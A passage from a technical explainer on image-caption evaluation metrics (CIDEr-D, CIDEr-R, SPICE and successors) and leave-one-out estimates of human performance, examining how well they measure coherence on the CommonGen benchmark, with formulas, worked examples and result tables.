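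$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min(\mathbf{g}^n(c),\mathbf{g}^n(s_j))\cdot\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The minimum caps each n-gram's weight in the candidate at its weight in the reference, so extra repetitions earn no credit. The exponential penalizes differences in length, where *l* is the number of words and σ is 6. A candidate keeps 88% of its score for a reference if their lengths differ by three words, 61% if they differ by six, and 14% if they differ by twelve. CIDEr-D also drops stemming, so a wrong word ending counts as a mismatch. It ranked sentences much as the original CIDEr did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

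The score is still averaged over the four lengths, and the factor of 10 makes its maximum 10. Many papers then multiply by 100, so a reported score of 120 is 12% of the maximum. Scores stay low because no caption can fully match several differently worded references at once.

### Whether CIDEr measures associations

The role-swapped frisbee sentence is a simple test of the CommonGen paper's claim. With equal weights for all n-grams, its cosines with the reference are 1 for single words, 5/9 for bigrams, 3/8 for trigrams and 2/7 for 4-grams, which average 0.55 out of 1. The harmless version with "guy" and "puppy" scores 0.51. The sensible sentence about a dog catching a frisbee "thrown by its owner" scores 0.11 without stemming. CIDEr ranks the three sentences in the same order as BLEU.

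Rarity weights can't make the single-word part of the score sensitive to word order, because two sentences with the same words have identical vectors whatever the weights are. The weights may also reduce the penalty for mistakes about who did what. If "man" appears in the reference captions for 300 of 1,000 images and "frisbee" in those for 10, their rarity weights are 1.2 and 4.6, so getting the person wrong lowers the score much less than getting the object wrong.

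The claim is true in a limited sense. The bigram "dog catches" links an animal with an action, and it is rare enough to have a high weight. But the link disappears when other words separate the two, as in "the dog leaps up and catches".

Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, give an example with actual rarity weights. The reference is "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle." Replacing "girl" with "dog" produces a caption with a CIDEr-D score of 5.37, while the correct caption "A young girl is about to blow out her candle" scores 4.52. The correct caption scored higher in only one of 15 such comparisons. The researchers wrote the examples to expose weaknesses and used a single reference, so the failure rate on ordinary captions is surely lower.

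González-Chávez and colleagues ran a larger test on 5,000 COCO images. They used one human caption per image as the candidate and the other four as references. They made worse candidates by replacing 25% or 50% of the words with random common ones, or by substituting a caption from another image. In a separate test, they kept all the words but shuffled 25%, 50% or 100% of them. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the captions and the known order of quality.

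| Metric | Words or captions replaced | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| CIDEr | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.71 |

CIDEr does better than any other metric in the table when the words are wrong, but worse than all of them except BLEU-1 when only the word order is wrong. This is probably because shuffling doesn't change the quarter of the score based on single words, and human captions of the same image share few longer n-grams anyway. The test pools captions for all the images, so a shuffled caption of an easy image can score higher than an intact caption of a hard one. Comparing versions of the same caption would probably give higher correlations for every metric.

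CIDEr is therefore better described as a measure of whether a sentence uses the right distinctive words. On CommonGen, it probably overlaps a good deal with coverage. The required words should appear in all of an item's references but in few of the references for other concept-sets, so they have high weights. A sentence that includes them gets much of the single-word credit, whether or not the scene makes sense.

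### Weights that depend on the test set

A candidate's CIDEr score depends partly on references written for other inputs. *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022), a paper on captions for sound recordings, points out that this happens because CIDEr calculates each n-gram's rarity over the whole corpus. "Frisbee", which has a weight of 4.6 in the example above, would have a weight of zero in a test set where every photograph's references mentioned a frisbee. If the test set were a single image, every n-gram in its references would have a weight of log(1), which is zero, and CIDEr couldn't score the caption.

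Systems can still be compared fairly if they all use the same test set, since the weights are then the same. Researchers can also calculate the weights once on a large, fixed collection. But the same caption may get different scores on a full test set and on a subset, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* adds that some papers don't state which version of CIDEr they used.

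### Typical captions and few references

CIDEr gives the highest score to the most ordinary description, and an unusual one can score very low however good it is. Vedantam and colleagues show this with 48 captions of a man fishing, each scored against the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" ranks first. The nonsensical "A man is rowing a man in a river" ranks 47th, and "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" ranks last.

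The fisherman sentence's low rank is correct by the metric's own standard, since few people described the picture that way. Vedantam and colleagues defend this standard as more objective than a quality score, which would require someone to decide how much weight to give grammar, accuracy and choice of detail. Their defence is reasonable for captions of a simple photograph, but weaker for CommonGen, where a good description of one plausible scene loses credit when the references describe others.

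Consensus is also hard to estimate from a few references. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the PASCAL-50S test with five references per image, about as many as CommonGen has. CIDEr's average accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 84% in the original study, which used 48 references. METEOR's was 80.1% and ROUGE-L's was 78.1%. On pairs of machine captions, CIDEr's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 64.8%. Much of CIDEr's advantage over older metrics therefore depends on having many more references than most datasets provide.

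With a single long reference, the length penalty causes further trouble. Dos Santos and colleagues worked with #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, written largely for blind readers. Each image has one description, with an average length of 37.8 words and a standard deviation of 26.8, compared with 10.5 and 2.2 for COCO. CIDEr-D penalises a difference of ten words equally whether the reference has ten words or a hundred. Their revised metric, CIDEr-R, measures the difference relative to the reference's length:

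$$\text{Pen}_L = e^{-\left(\frac{l(c)-l(s)}{l(s)}\right)^2}$$

For a 28-word description and a 38-word reference, CIDEr-D's penalty multiplies the score by 0.25, while $\text{Pen}_L$ is 0.93. CIDEr-R combines $\text{Pen}_L$ with a repetition penalty, $\text{Pen}_R$, which becomes harsher as word counts depart from those in the reference. The full penalty is $\text{Pen}_R^{0.8}\cdot\text{Pen}_L^{0.2}$, so repetition counts for more than length. On PASCAL-50S, CIDEr-R performed about as well as CIDEr-D overall and 1.2 percentage points better on pairs of machine captions with one reference. Neither penalty addresses the role swap, which leaves length and word counts unchanged.

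### Training systems to maximise CIDEr

Developers often train captioning models with CIDEr as the reward. The usual method, self-critical sequence training, samples captions from the model and raises the probability of those that score higher than the model's default output. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the metric.

Dos Santos and colleagues trained the same captioning model with CIDEr-D and with CIDEr-R. On a subset of COCO with one reference per image, the model trained on CIDEr-D captioned a photograph "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". The model trained on CIDEr-R produced "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". On #PraCegoVer, the CIDEr-D model repeated the Portuguese words for "aerial" and "houses" several times in one description. Clipping removes credit for the extra copies, but a caption 15 words shorter than its reference keeps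 only 4% of its score, so padding it with repeated words can still raise its score.

The fault is less serious on ordinary captions. On the full COCO dataset, with five references of similar length, training on CIDEr-D produced good captions. Each model did better on the metric used to train it. The CIDEr-D model scored 120.5 on CIDEr-D, against 116.2 for the CIDEr-R model, which scored 124.2 on CIDEr-R, against 121.6 for the CIDEr-D model. We can't tell from these scores which model writes better captions. The paper supports CIDEr-R as a reward mostly with automatic scores and selected examples, without human ratings of the two models' captions.

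González-Chávez and colleagues found a different problem in Meshed-Memory Transformer, a captioning model trained with CIDEr as a reward. It had the highest CIDEr score of any model at the time, but many of its captions looked incomplete. The researchers noticed this while reading the output and didn't count the incomplete captions. CIDEr's formula may explain why they occur. A caption that stops after "on a" adds only a few common words with little weight, but one that continues and names the wrong object adds a rare word, which lengthens its vector and lowers its similarity to every reference. Meshed-Memory Transformer also beat a rival, ConvCap, on CLIPScore, which doesn't use references, so its high CIDEr score probably reflected some real skill at describing images as well as a habit learned from the reward.

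### CIDEr against newer caption metrics

CIDEr still predicts human ratings of captions better than BLEU and ROUGE do, but newer metrics now predict them better than CIDEr. The table gives results collected in *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026). The first three columns are Kendall correlations with human ratings of single captions on three datasets. The last column shows how often a metric, given one reference, scored a correct caption higher than a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle".

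| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Composite | Nebula | Wrong noun detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 71.7% |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 82.5% |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 87.2% |
| Pearl | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 96.5% |
| RIGEL | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 99.1% |

CLIPScore compares the caption directly with the image, using a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. Pearl and RIGEL, both trained on human ratings, use the image and the references. CIDEr does slightly better than CLIPScore on Nebula, and with four references it detects more of the wrong nouns than CLIPScore does (90.6%). It does much worse than Pearl and RIGEL on every dataset.

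Much of the newer metrics' advantage may come from using the image, which no metric can do on CommonGen. CLAIR is a closer comparison because it has GPT-3.5 rate a candidate against the references without the image. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports correlations for CLAIR of 0.48 on Flickr8K-Expert and 0.61 on Composite, compared with 0.44 and 0.38 for CIDEr. On PASCAL-50S, however, CIDEr picked the correct caption for 80.1% of pairs and CLAIR for 78.7%. A language model comparing the same texts can therefore judge caption quality better than CIDEr, though CIDEr is just as good at identifying the more typical caption. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would probably do better on both tasks.

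CIDEr's remaining advantages are speed and independence from any language model. Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, timed metrics on three standard test sets. CIDEr took less than 0.01 hours, Pearl 0.043 hours and CLAIR 8.3 hours. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges favour their own output. CIDEr doesn't have this bias, although it favours systems trained to maximise it.

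The table may also make CIDEr look more useful than it is for current systems. *BEiTScore* (2026) argues that the standard benchmarks consist mainly of relatively short captions and aren't enough to assess a metric. Current multimodal models can write much longer captions, and Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) write in *ITIScore* that existing metrics agree poorly with people, especially on long, detailed captions. CIDEr-D's length penalty alone would be enough to cause this, since it reduces an accurate 40-word caption to about four millionths of its score when the references are ten words long.

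## SPICE: comparing objects, attributes and relations

CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words, but it still compares sentences by the word sequences they share. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) instead compares what captions assert.

SPICE (Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation) extracts the claims that captions make and counts how many the candidate shares with the references. For example, the caption "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" makes six claims: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. SPICE is the only metric in the CommonGen paper that explicitly records who does what to whom, so it is the most plausible measure among them of associations between concepts.

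### From a sentence to a list of tuples

A SPICE program first runs a dependency parser, which works out the grammatical links between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Three further steps simplify expressions of quantity, replace pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and handle plurals. Nine hand-written rules then turn the result into a scene graph, a network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. One rule, for example, takes "young girl" and attaches the attribute *young* to the object *girl*. For a caption *c*, the graph is

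$$G(c) = \langle O(c), E(c), K(c)\rangle$$

where *O* is the set of objects, *E* the relations between pairs of objects, and *K* the attributes. The program builds a graph for each reference and merges them into a single graph, *G(S)*, in which synonymous objects become one. It then lists everything in a graph as tuples, with one element for an object, two for an attribute and three for a relation:

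$$T(G(c)) = O(c) \cup E(c) \cup K(c)$$

Two tuples match if their words have the same base forms or are synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. With ⊗ standing for the set of matching tuples, the score is the F1 of precision and recall:

$$P = \frac{|T(G(c)) \otimes T(G(S))|}{|T(G(c))|},\qquad R = \frac{|T(G(c)) \otimes T(G(S))|}{|T(G(S))|},\qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

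SPICE gives a tuple credit only if every element matches. Anderson and colleagues chose this rule because relations such as *in* and *on* are so common that they arguably deserve no credit when they link the wrong objects.

### The role swap again

Suppose the parser makes no mistakes and the reference is "A man throws a frisbee and a dog catches the frisbee". It has three objects (*man*, *dog*, *frisbee*) and two relations (*man–throw–frisbee* and *dog–catch–frisbee*). Swapping the man and the dog keeps all three objects but changes both relations, so precision and recall are both 3/5 and SPICE is 0.6. ROUGE-1 gives the swapped sentence a perfect score.

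The SPICE score therefore reflects the error, but the sentence still gets 0.6 just for naming the right objects. The table compares this sentence with four other candidates for the same reference.

| Candidate | Tuples | Matching | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog throws a frisbee and a man catches the frisbee. | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it. | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
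| A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it. | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A guy throws a frisbee and a puppy catches the frisbee. | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A man, a dog and a frisbee. | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

The second sentence is one of CommonGen's human references and the third is BART's output. The human sentence ties with the role swap because changing "man" to "boy" leaves one object and one relation unmatched. BART's sentence scores higher than both because SPICE keeps only one node for each type of object. BART's two dogs become a single dog that throws and catches the frisbee, so the graph has fewer unmatched tuples.

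The synonym version does worst because WordNet lists a puppy as a kind of dog and a guy as a kind of man, not as synonyms. Changing one noun also prevents every relation it belongs to from matching. The bare list of objects does best because it contains no false relations. Anderson and colleagues added a rule that keeps every noun as an object even if the parser finds no relation for it, so a list like this gets full credit for its nouns.

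More references help. If the human sentence about the boy becomes a second reference, the merged graph gains *boy* and *boy–throw–frisbee*, for a total of seven tuples. "A boy throws a frisbee and a dog catches it" now scores 0.83, BART's sentence 0.55 and the role swap 0.50. But the reference about the man also scores only 0.83 against the merged graph, because it doesn't mention the boy. Scores therefore tend to fall with more references, and a good sentence can have a low SPICE score.

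### Agreement with ratings of captions

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on 15 systems from a 2015 captioning competition and a set of human captions, using 1,000 COCO images with 40 reference captions each. The table gives system-level Pearson correlations with three human judgements: how often people rated a caption at least as good as a human one, how correct they found the captions, and how detailed they found them.

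| Metric | As good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

SPICE has the highest correlation in every column, though its correlation with detail falls just short of statistical significance. Its large lead in the first column may depend heavily on one data point, the human captions. SPICE ranked them first, as people did, while METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. But they don't explain the whole result, because SPICE was also the only metric to identify the five best systems. Matching synonyms contributed little, since the correlation was still 0.84 without it.

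SPICE's advantage almost disappears for single captions. On Flickr8K, its Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.73 between human raters. On PASCAL-50S with five references, SPICE was the best metric at choosing between two machine captions, with 68.2% accuracy against 66.8% for METEOR and 64.6% for CIDEr. But this test counted ties as correct, which favours metrics that often give two captions the same score. SPICE may be one of them, because Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *FACTUAL*, estimate that about a third of the pairs in a different caption test tie under SPICE.

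Researchers can calculate SPICE separately for each kind of tuple. In the 2015 competition, a Microsoft system scored 0.063 for colours, against 0.055 for the human captions, but only 0.033 for numbers, against 0.095 for the human captions. A developer could learn from this that the system's counting needed improvement, which a single BLEU score wouldn't show.

The same breakdown shows that SPICE's score depends little on relations. The human captions scored 0.190 for objects but 0.023 for relations, and five of the systems matched that relation score or came within 0.002 of it. Merging 40 references partly explains the low scores. Even so, the relation score, which is the part of SPICE that could detect a role swap, hardly distinguished human captions from those of the 2015 systems.

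### CommonGen's ranking of six models

Lin and colleagues argue that caption metrics suit CommonGen because systems and people write about the same concepts. They supported this with the graduate students' plausibility judgements of 1,500 sentence pairs, which covered every pairing of six models on each of the 100 concept-sets. The students agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. The researchers ranked the models by the rate at which each came first, multiplied by its coverage, and compared this ranking with the one each metric produced. They report Spearman correlations of 0.94 for SPICE, 0.91 for CIDEr, 0.88 for both METEOR and ROUGE-2, and 0.78 for BLEU-4.

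Six models are too few to support distinctions this fine. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation for six models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{6(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking adds 2 to the sum and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. A second, separate swap lowers it to 0.89. SPICE's reported lead over ROUGE-2 is therefore equivalent to one such swap.

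Some of the reported figures also can't be right for six untied ranks. The sum of squared rank differences is always even, so the possible values nearest to 0.91 are 0.89 and 0.94, and the nearest to 0.78 is 0.77. The relevant columns in the paper's tables have no ties and give the following ranks.

| Model | First-place rate × coverage | People | SPICE | ROUGE-2 | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
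| BART | 25.60 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| T5-Large | 25.54 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-Gen | 19.19 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| UniLM | 18.73 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 17.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ConstLeven | 3.02 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

These ranks produce correlations of 0.94 for ROUGE-2 and METEOR, which rank the models identically, 0.89 for SPICE, 0.71 for CIDEr and 0.60 for BLEU-4. SPICE no longer has the highest correlation, but this result is fragile too, because BART leads T5 by only 0.06 in the human column. If T5 came first, SPICE's correlation would be 0.94 and ROUGE-2's 0.89, close to the published figures. The researchers may have used slightly different results from those they printed.

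ConstLeven makes every metric look better than it is. Every metric ranks it last, as people do, and a metric that ranked it last but put the other five models in random order would still have an average correlation of 0.43 with human judgments.

The weighting by coverage also matters. The students judged plausibility, using only concept-sets that all the models had covered, so their unweighted ranking is the better test of coherence. SPICE has a correlation of 0.83 with that ranking, compared with 0.77 for ROUGE-2, 0.66 for CIDEr and 0.60 for BLEU-4. SPICE again beats ROUGE-2 by only the smallest possible margin, so the ranking is not good evidence that SPICE measures coherence on CommonGen better than a count of shared bigrams.

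The students placed UniLM fifth for plausibility, but SPICE ranks it third. For *hand*, *sink*, *soap* and *wash*, UniLM wrote "hands washing soap in the sink", which includes the right objects but has the hands washing the soap. CommonGen's input gives every system most of the objects, so object matches probably reveal even less about a sentence than they do in captioning, where the system has to recognise the objects in a picture.

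### Better parsers and softer matching

The worked example assumed a perfect parse, which SPICE often doesn't get. *Video Description* (2018) describes a hypothetical parser that takes "white dog swimming through river" and labels "swimming" as the object and "dog" as its attribute, which would give an accurate caption a very low score. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) also warns that SPICE depends heavily on parse quality.

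Li and colleagues had three students check the output of SPICE's parser. On average, the students judged 49% of the scene graphs complete and 57% correct. In one caption about tennis balls resting on a racket, the parser made "rest" an attribute of the racket. It also misses negation, so it adds a shirt to the scene graph when a caption says "without a shirt".

To train a better parser, Li and colleagues had people write careful scene graphs for 40,369 captions. Annotators chose verbs and prepositions from fixed lists so that they would describe the same relation the same way, and three experts corrected the results. The students judged 92% of the new parser's graphs complete and 93% correct.

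This large improvement in parsing barely changed SPICE's agreement with people. Its Kendall correlation on Flickr8K rose from 0.448 to 0.451, and its accuracy at detecting a wrong noun in a caption, given one reference, rose from 76.3% to 76.7%. Exact matching seems to limit SPICE more than parsing does, although Anderson and colleagues had hoped that better parsing would improve it. If the references don't contain the correct noun or a listed synonym, replacing that noun with a wrong one may leave the score unchanged, which produces many of the ties.

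Li and colleagues therefore proposed SoftSPICE, which turns each tuple into a vector with a neural network and finds the most similar tuple in the references:

$$\text{SoftSPICE} = \frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{e_c \in V_c}\max_{e_r \in V_r}\cos(e_c, e_r)$$

where $V_c$ and $V_r$ are the vectors for the candidate and the references. With the new parser, this raised the Flickr8K correlation to 0.534 and accuracy on the wrong-noun test to 85.7%. The better parser also made more difference here, since SoftSPICE with the old one reached only 78.5% on the wrong-noun test.

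SoftSPICE would give "puppy" credit for being close to "dog", but it restores the partial credit that Anderson and colleagues deliberately left out, and *dog–throw–frisbee* is probably quite close to *man–throw–frisbee* too. Li and colleagues didn't test role swaps, so SoftSPICE may agree better with people overall but be less sensitive to this kind of incoherence. The formula also averages only over the candidate's tuples, so it doesn't directly penalize omitting part of the scene.

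### Fluency and plausibility

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE does not measure fluency and assumes captions are well formed. A system could game it by producing objects, attributes and relations with little regard for grammar. They suggest adding a separate fluency measure where this is a risk, but they left one out of SPICE to keep the score easy to interpret.

The shuffling test by González-Chávez and colleagues shows the effect of this choice. SPICE had a correlation of only 0.23 with the known order of quality, far below BERTScore's. It still did better than CIDEr, probably because the parser extracts different relations from scrambled words. When random words replaced the original ones, SPICE's correlation was 0.66, slightly below CIDEr's.

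Current models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so the lack of a plausibility check is now the more serious fault. SPICE penalises a claim only for being absent from the references, so an absurd addition lowers the score as much as a sensible one. For example, "A man throws a frisbee in a park and a dog catches the frisbee" adds two tuples to the frisbee reference, one for the park and one for the relation *in*, and scores 0.83. Replacing "park" with "volcano" gives the same score.

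On CommonGen, where a system has to invent the setting, SPICE therefore tends to penalise originality and absurdity alike.

### Scene graphs in current evaluation

Researchers still use SPICE. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes, and Koyama and colleagues list it as a metric that remains standard.

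On the usual tests of short captions, SPICE now performs about as well as CIDEr but much worse than the best metrics. Hirano and colleagues report Kendall correlations for SPICE of 0.45 on Flickr8K-Expert, 0.40 on Composite and 0.47 on Nebula. All three are within 0.03 of CIDEr's, but 0.08 to 0.20 below those of their own metric, Pearl. SPICE detected wrong nouns with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr. It took 0.089 hours to score three test sets, about twice as long as Pearl and at least nine times as long as CIDEr. *VCRScore* (2025) examined captioning models one at a time and found some slightly negative correlations between SPICE and human ratings.

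Long descriptions are a harder test because they contain many objects of the same type. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, object that SPICE doesn't track which individual an attribute or relation belongs to. In their example, a painting has a figure in white at the centre and a man pouring water on the right. SPICE gave the higher score to a description that wrongly put the man with the water in the centre.

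Their metric, PoSh, also extracts scene graphs, but it gives each person or thing a distinguishing label, such as "woman in white". A language model then takes each object, attribute and relation from one text and rates from 1 to 5 how clearly the other text mentions it. Checking the candidate's claims against the reference finds mistakes, and checking the reference's claims against the candidate finds omissions. The language model can recognise paraphrases, so PoSh doesn't depend on exact matches or a list of synonyms.

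Ananthram and colleagues tested it on four models' descriptions of 100 works of art, using 600 comparisons by art history students. They also used votes from *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 6,000 human comparisons of detailed captions, mostly of everyday scenes. The first three columns of the table are Spearman correlations with the students' comparisons, and the last is the correlation with CapArena's human ranking of 14 models.

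| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality | CapArena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| SPICE | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| CAPTURE | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

SPICE finds omissions in the art descriptions better than GPT-4o does, perhaps because it compares every item in the reference, while a judge giving one overall score may overlook some. On CapArena, however, SPICE ranks the models much less accurately than a simple word count does. Cheng and colleagues found that older metrics are systematically biased for or against particular models, and that averaging over many captions doesn't remove these biases. SPICE may be biased against models that write accurate details the reference leaves out, since each such detail lowers precision. CAPTURE is another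 scene-graph metric for detailed captions.

Evaluations of detailed captions now rely mainly on language models. *RubiCap* (2026) uses several LLM judges along with CAPTURE and reports BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR only for completeness.

PoSh could in principle score CommonGen sentences, since it needs only text, and it should detect the role swap because it checks each relation separately. But it instructs the language model not to infer details that the other text doesn't state. So if the reference mentions no location, a sentence about throwing a frisbee in a park should get about the same score as one about throwing a frisbee in a volcano.

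## Estimating human performance by holding out references

T5-Large's SPICE score of 28.86 out of 100 on CommonGen is hard to interpret without a human score for the same task, because SPICE often gives good sentences low scores. CommonGen has no human-written sentences besides the references, so it scores each reference against the others and averages the results. This average is called the leave-one-out score, and many benchmarks report it as human performance.

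### The procedure

Suppose every input in a test set has *C* references. Arrange them in *C* columns, so that each column contains one reference for every input. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Treat the first column as if it were a system's output.
2. Score it against the other *C* − 1 columns.
3. Put it back and do the same with each remaining column.
4. Average the *C* scores.

For a metric *M* and columns $R_1,\dots,R_C$, Caglayan and colleagues write this as

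$$L_M = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} M\big(R_i,\ \{R_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

The program scores a whole column at once because BLEU pools n-gram counts over the test set and CIDEr computes its rarity weights from the test set. For a metric like SPICE, which scores each sentence separately, scoring every reference individually gives the same average.

In crowd-sourced data the columns are usually arbitrary, since each worker writes for only some of the inputs. Caglayan and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of COCO's five columns averaged 19.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. On a Chinese-to-English translation test set with four references, the average was 38.2 and the standard deviation was 2.2. If one translator wrote each of those columns, as is common in such test sets, the larger spread probably reflects differences between translators.

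### Random draws, a fixed caption and the ROUGE jackknife

Rotating whole columns is awkward when inputs have different numbers of references, as MSVD's videos do. In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) instead picked one caption at random for each image or video and scored these picks against the remaining captions. They averaged the results of 750 repetitions, which they found was enough for a stable mean. They could not have tried every combination, since 5,000 images with five captions each allow $5^{5000}$ selections. They dropped inputs with only one caption, and if a chosen caption had an exact duplicate, they left the duplicate among the references to make the human score as high as possible.

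When every input has the same number of references, random draws and full rotation should give nearly the same answer. But Chan and colleagues report a human BLEU of 15.2 for COCO, more than four points below the 19.5 that Caglayan and colleagues found. The sampling method can't explain a gap that large. The two teams may have used different test images or split the text into words differently, and Chan and colleagues note that captioning papers follow no standard for this. Comparing one paper's human estimate with another paper's system scores is therefore risky.

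The variant that needs the least computation holds out the same reference column for every item. Caglayan and colleagues did this in their word-replacement tests, where the chosen COCO column had a BLEU score of 19.95, close to the average for all five. This works less well if the held-out reference comes from a different source than the others. In *SummEval*, crowd workers wrote ten of the 11 references for each article, and the other is a set of highlights scraped from a news site. In *References Matter* (2025), Casola, Liu and colleagues scored the scraped summaries against the other ten references. On n-gram metrics, the scraped summaries scored lower than every system's output in all cases but one. An estimate of human performance based on them would partly measure how much news-site highlights differ from summaries written on request.

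The original ROUGE software's practice of leaving out one reference at a time, called jackknifing, is a related method that applies to systems as well as people. Given *m* references, the software finds the candidate's highest score against any one reference in each subset of *m* − 1 and averages the *m* maxima. If $s_{(1)}$ is the candidate's highest score and $s_{(2)}$ the next highest, only one subset lacks the best-matching reference, so the result is

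$$\frac{(m-1)\,s_{(1)} + s_{(2)}}{m}$$

Suppose a system's summary is scored against four references, and its two highest scores are 0.5 and 0.3. Leaving out each reference in turn and averaging the best remaining scores gives the system 0.45 instead of 0.5. A human summary held out from *m* references is also scored against the other *m* − 1, so the comparison is fair.

### Five sentences about washing hands

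Lin and colleagues list five reference sentences for the words *hand*, *sink*, *soap* and *wash*, few enough to work through manually. The table gives each sentence's clipped bigram precision against the other four.

| Reference held out | Bigrams found in the other four | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A girl is washing her hands with soap in the bathroom sink. | her hands, hands with, with soap, soap in, in the | 5/11 |
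| I will wash each hand thoroughly with soap while at the sink. | with soap, at the, the sink | 3/11 |
| The child washed his hands in the sink with soap. | in the, the sink, with soap | 3/9 |
| A woman washes her hands with hand soap in a sink. | her hands, hands with, soap in | 3/10 |
| The girl uses soap to wash her hands at the sink. | her hands, at the, the sink | 3/10 |

The mean is 0.33, so about two thirds of the sentences' bigrams appear in none of the others, even though all five describe ordinary scenes and few readers would object to any of them. The sentences share only two trigrams, "her hands with" and "at the sink", and no 4-grams, so without smoothing each one would have a BLEU score of zero.

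### Why systems need the same number of references

For the same four words, BART wrote that a man "is washing his hands in a sink with soap" and is also "washing them with hand soap". Nine of the sentence's 16 bigrams occur somewhere in the five references, for a precision of 0.56. This isn't comparable with the human precision of 0.33, because each human sentence had only four references to match.

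A fair comparison requires scoring BART's sentence five times, leaving out a different reference each time. Without the reference about the woman, it loses the matches "in a", "a sink", "with hand" and "hand soap". Without the one about the child, it loses "his hands", "hands in" and "sink with", and without the one about the bathroom sink, it loses "is washing". Removing either of the other two doesn't change the count. The match counts are therefore 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9, an average of 7.4 out of 16, or 0.46.

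The extra reference accounted for 0.10 of BART's apparent lead of 0.23 over people. BART still scores higher than people, even though its text describes washing the hands twice. Systems often beat the leave-one-out score without writing better than people do.

The same correction matters on full test sets. Caglayan and colleagues report that a COCO captioning model's BLEU score fell from 34.4 with all five references to 30.3 when they scored it against four at a time. Its CIDEr score only fell from 1.06 to 1.05, because CIDEr averages over the references instead of pooling matches from all of them. Collecting an additional human caption, as Chen and colleagues did for COCO, also avoids the mismatch and leaves the reference set intact, but it costs more.

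### CommonGen's human row

The final version of the CommonGen paper reports human performance as 46.49 for BLEU-4, 37.64 for CIDEr, 52.43 for SPICE and 99.33 for coverage. Lin and colleagues describe the calculation as equivalent to measuring agreement between annotators with each metric, and say that a system with better generative ability than the average crowd worker should exceed these scores. The USC INK Lab leaderboard labels the same figures "Upper Bound", which contradicts their reading, since some individual workers will score above the average.

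Calling the score "agreement" is reasonable for BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE, as long as low agreement isn't taken as a sign of bad work. If two people label the same photograph "cat" and "dog", at least one is probably wrong, but the five sentences about washing hands can differ and all be right because the task allows many answers. The prediction about better systems is harder to defend, because a more skilled writer would exceed the average only if skill brought their wording closer to other people's, and vivid or unusual sentences may well move it further away.

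Human coverage is the share of required words that people used. It doesn't measure agreement and needs no references, so holding one out doesn't change it. The test concept-sets have 4.5 words on average. If each incomplete sentence lacks one word, a coverage of 99.33% means that about three sentences in 100 are incomplete. Some of those may be scoring errors, as when "sewing machine" wasn't counted as using *sew*.

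### The CIDEr scale

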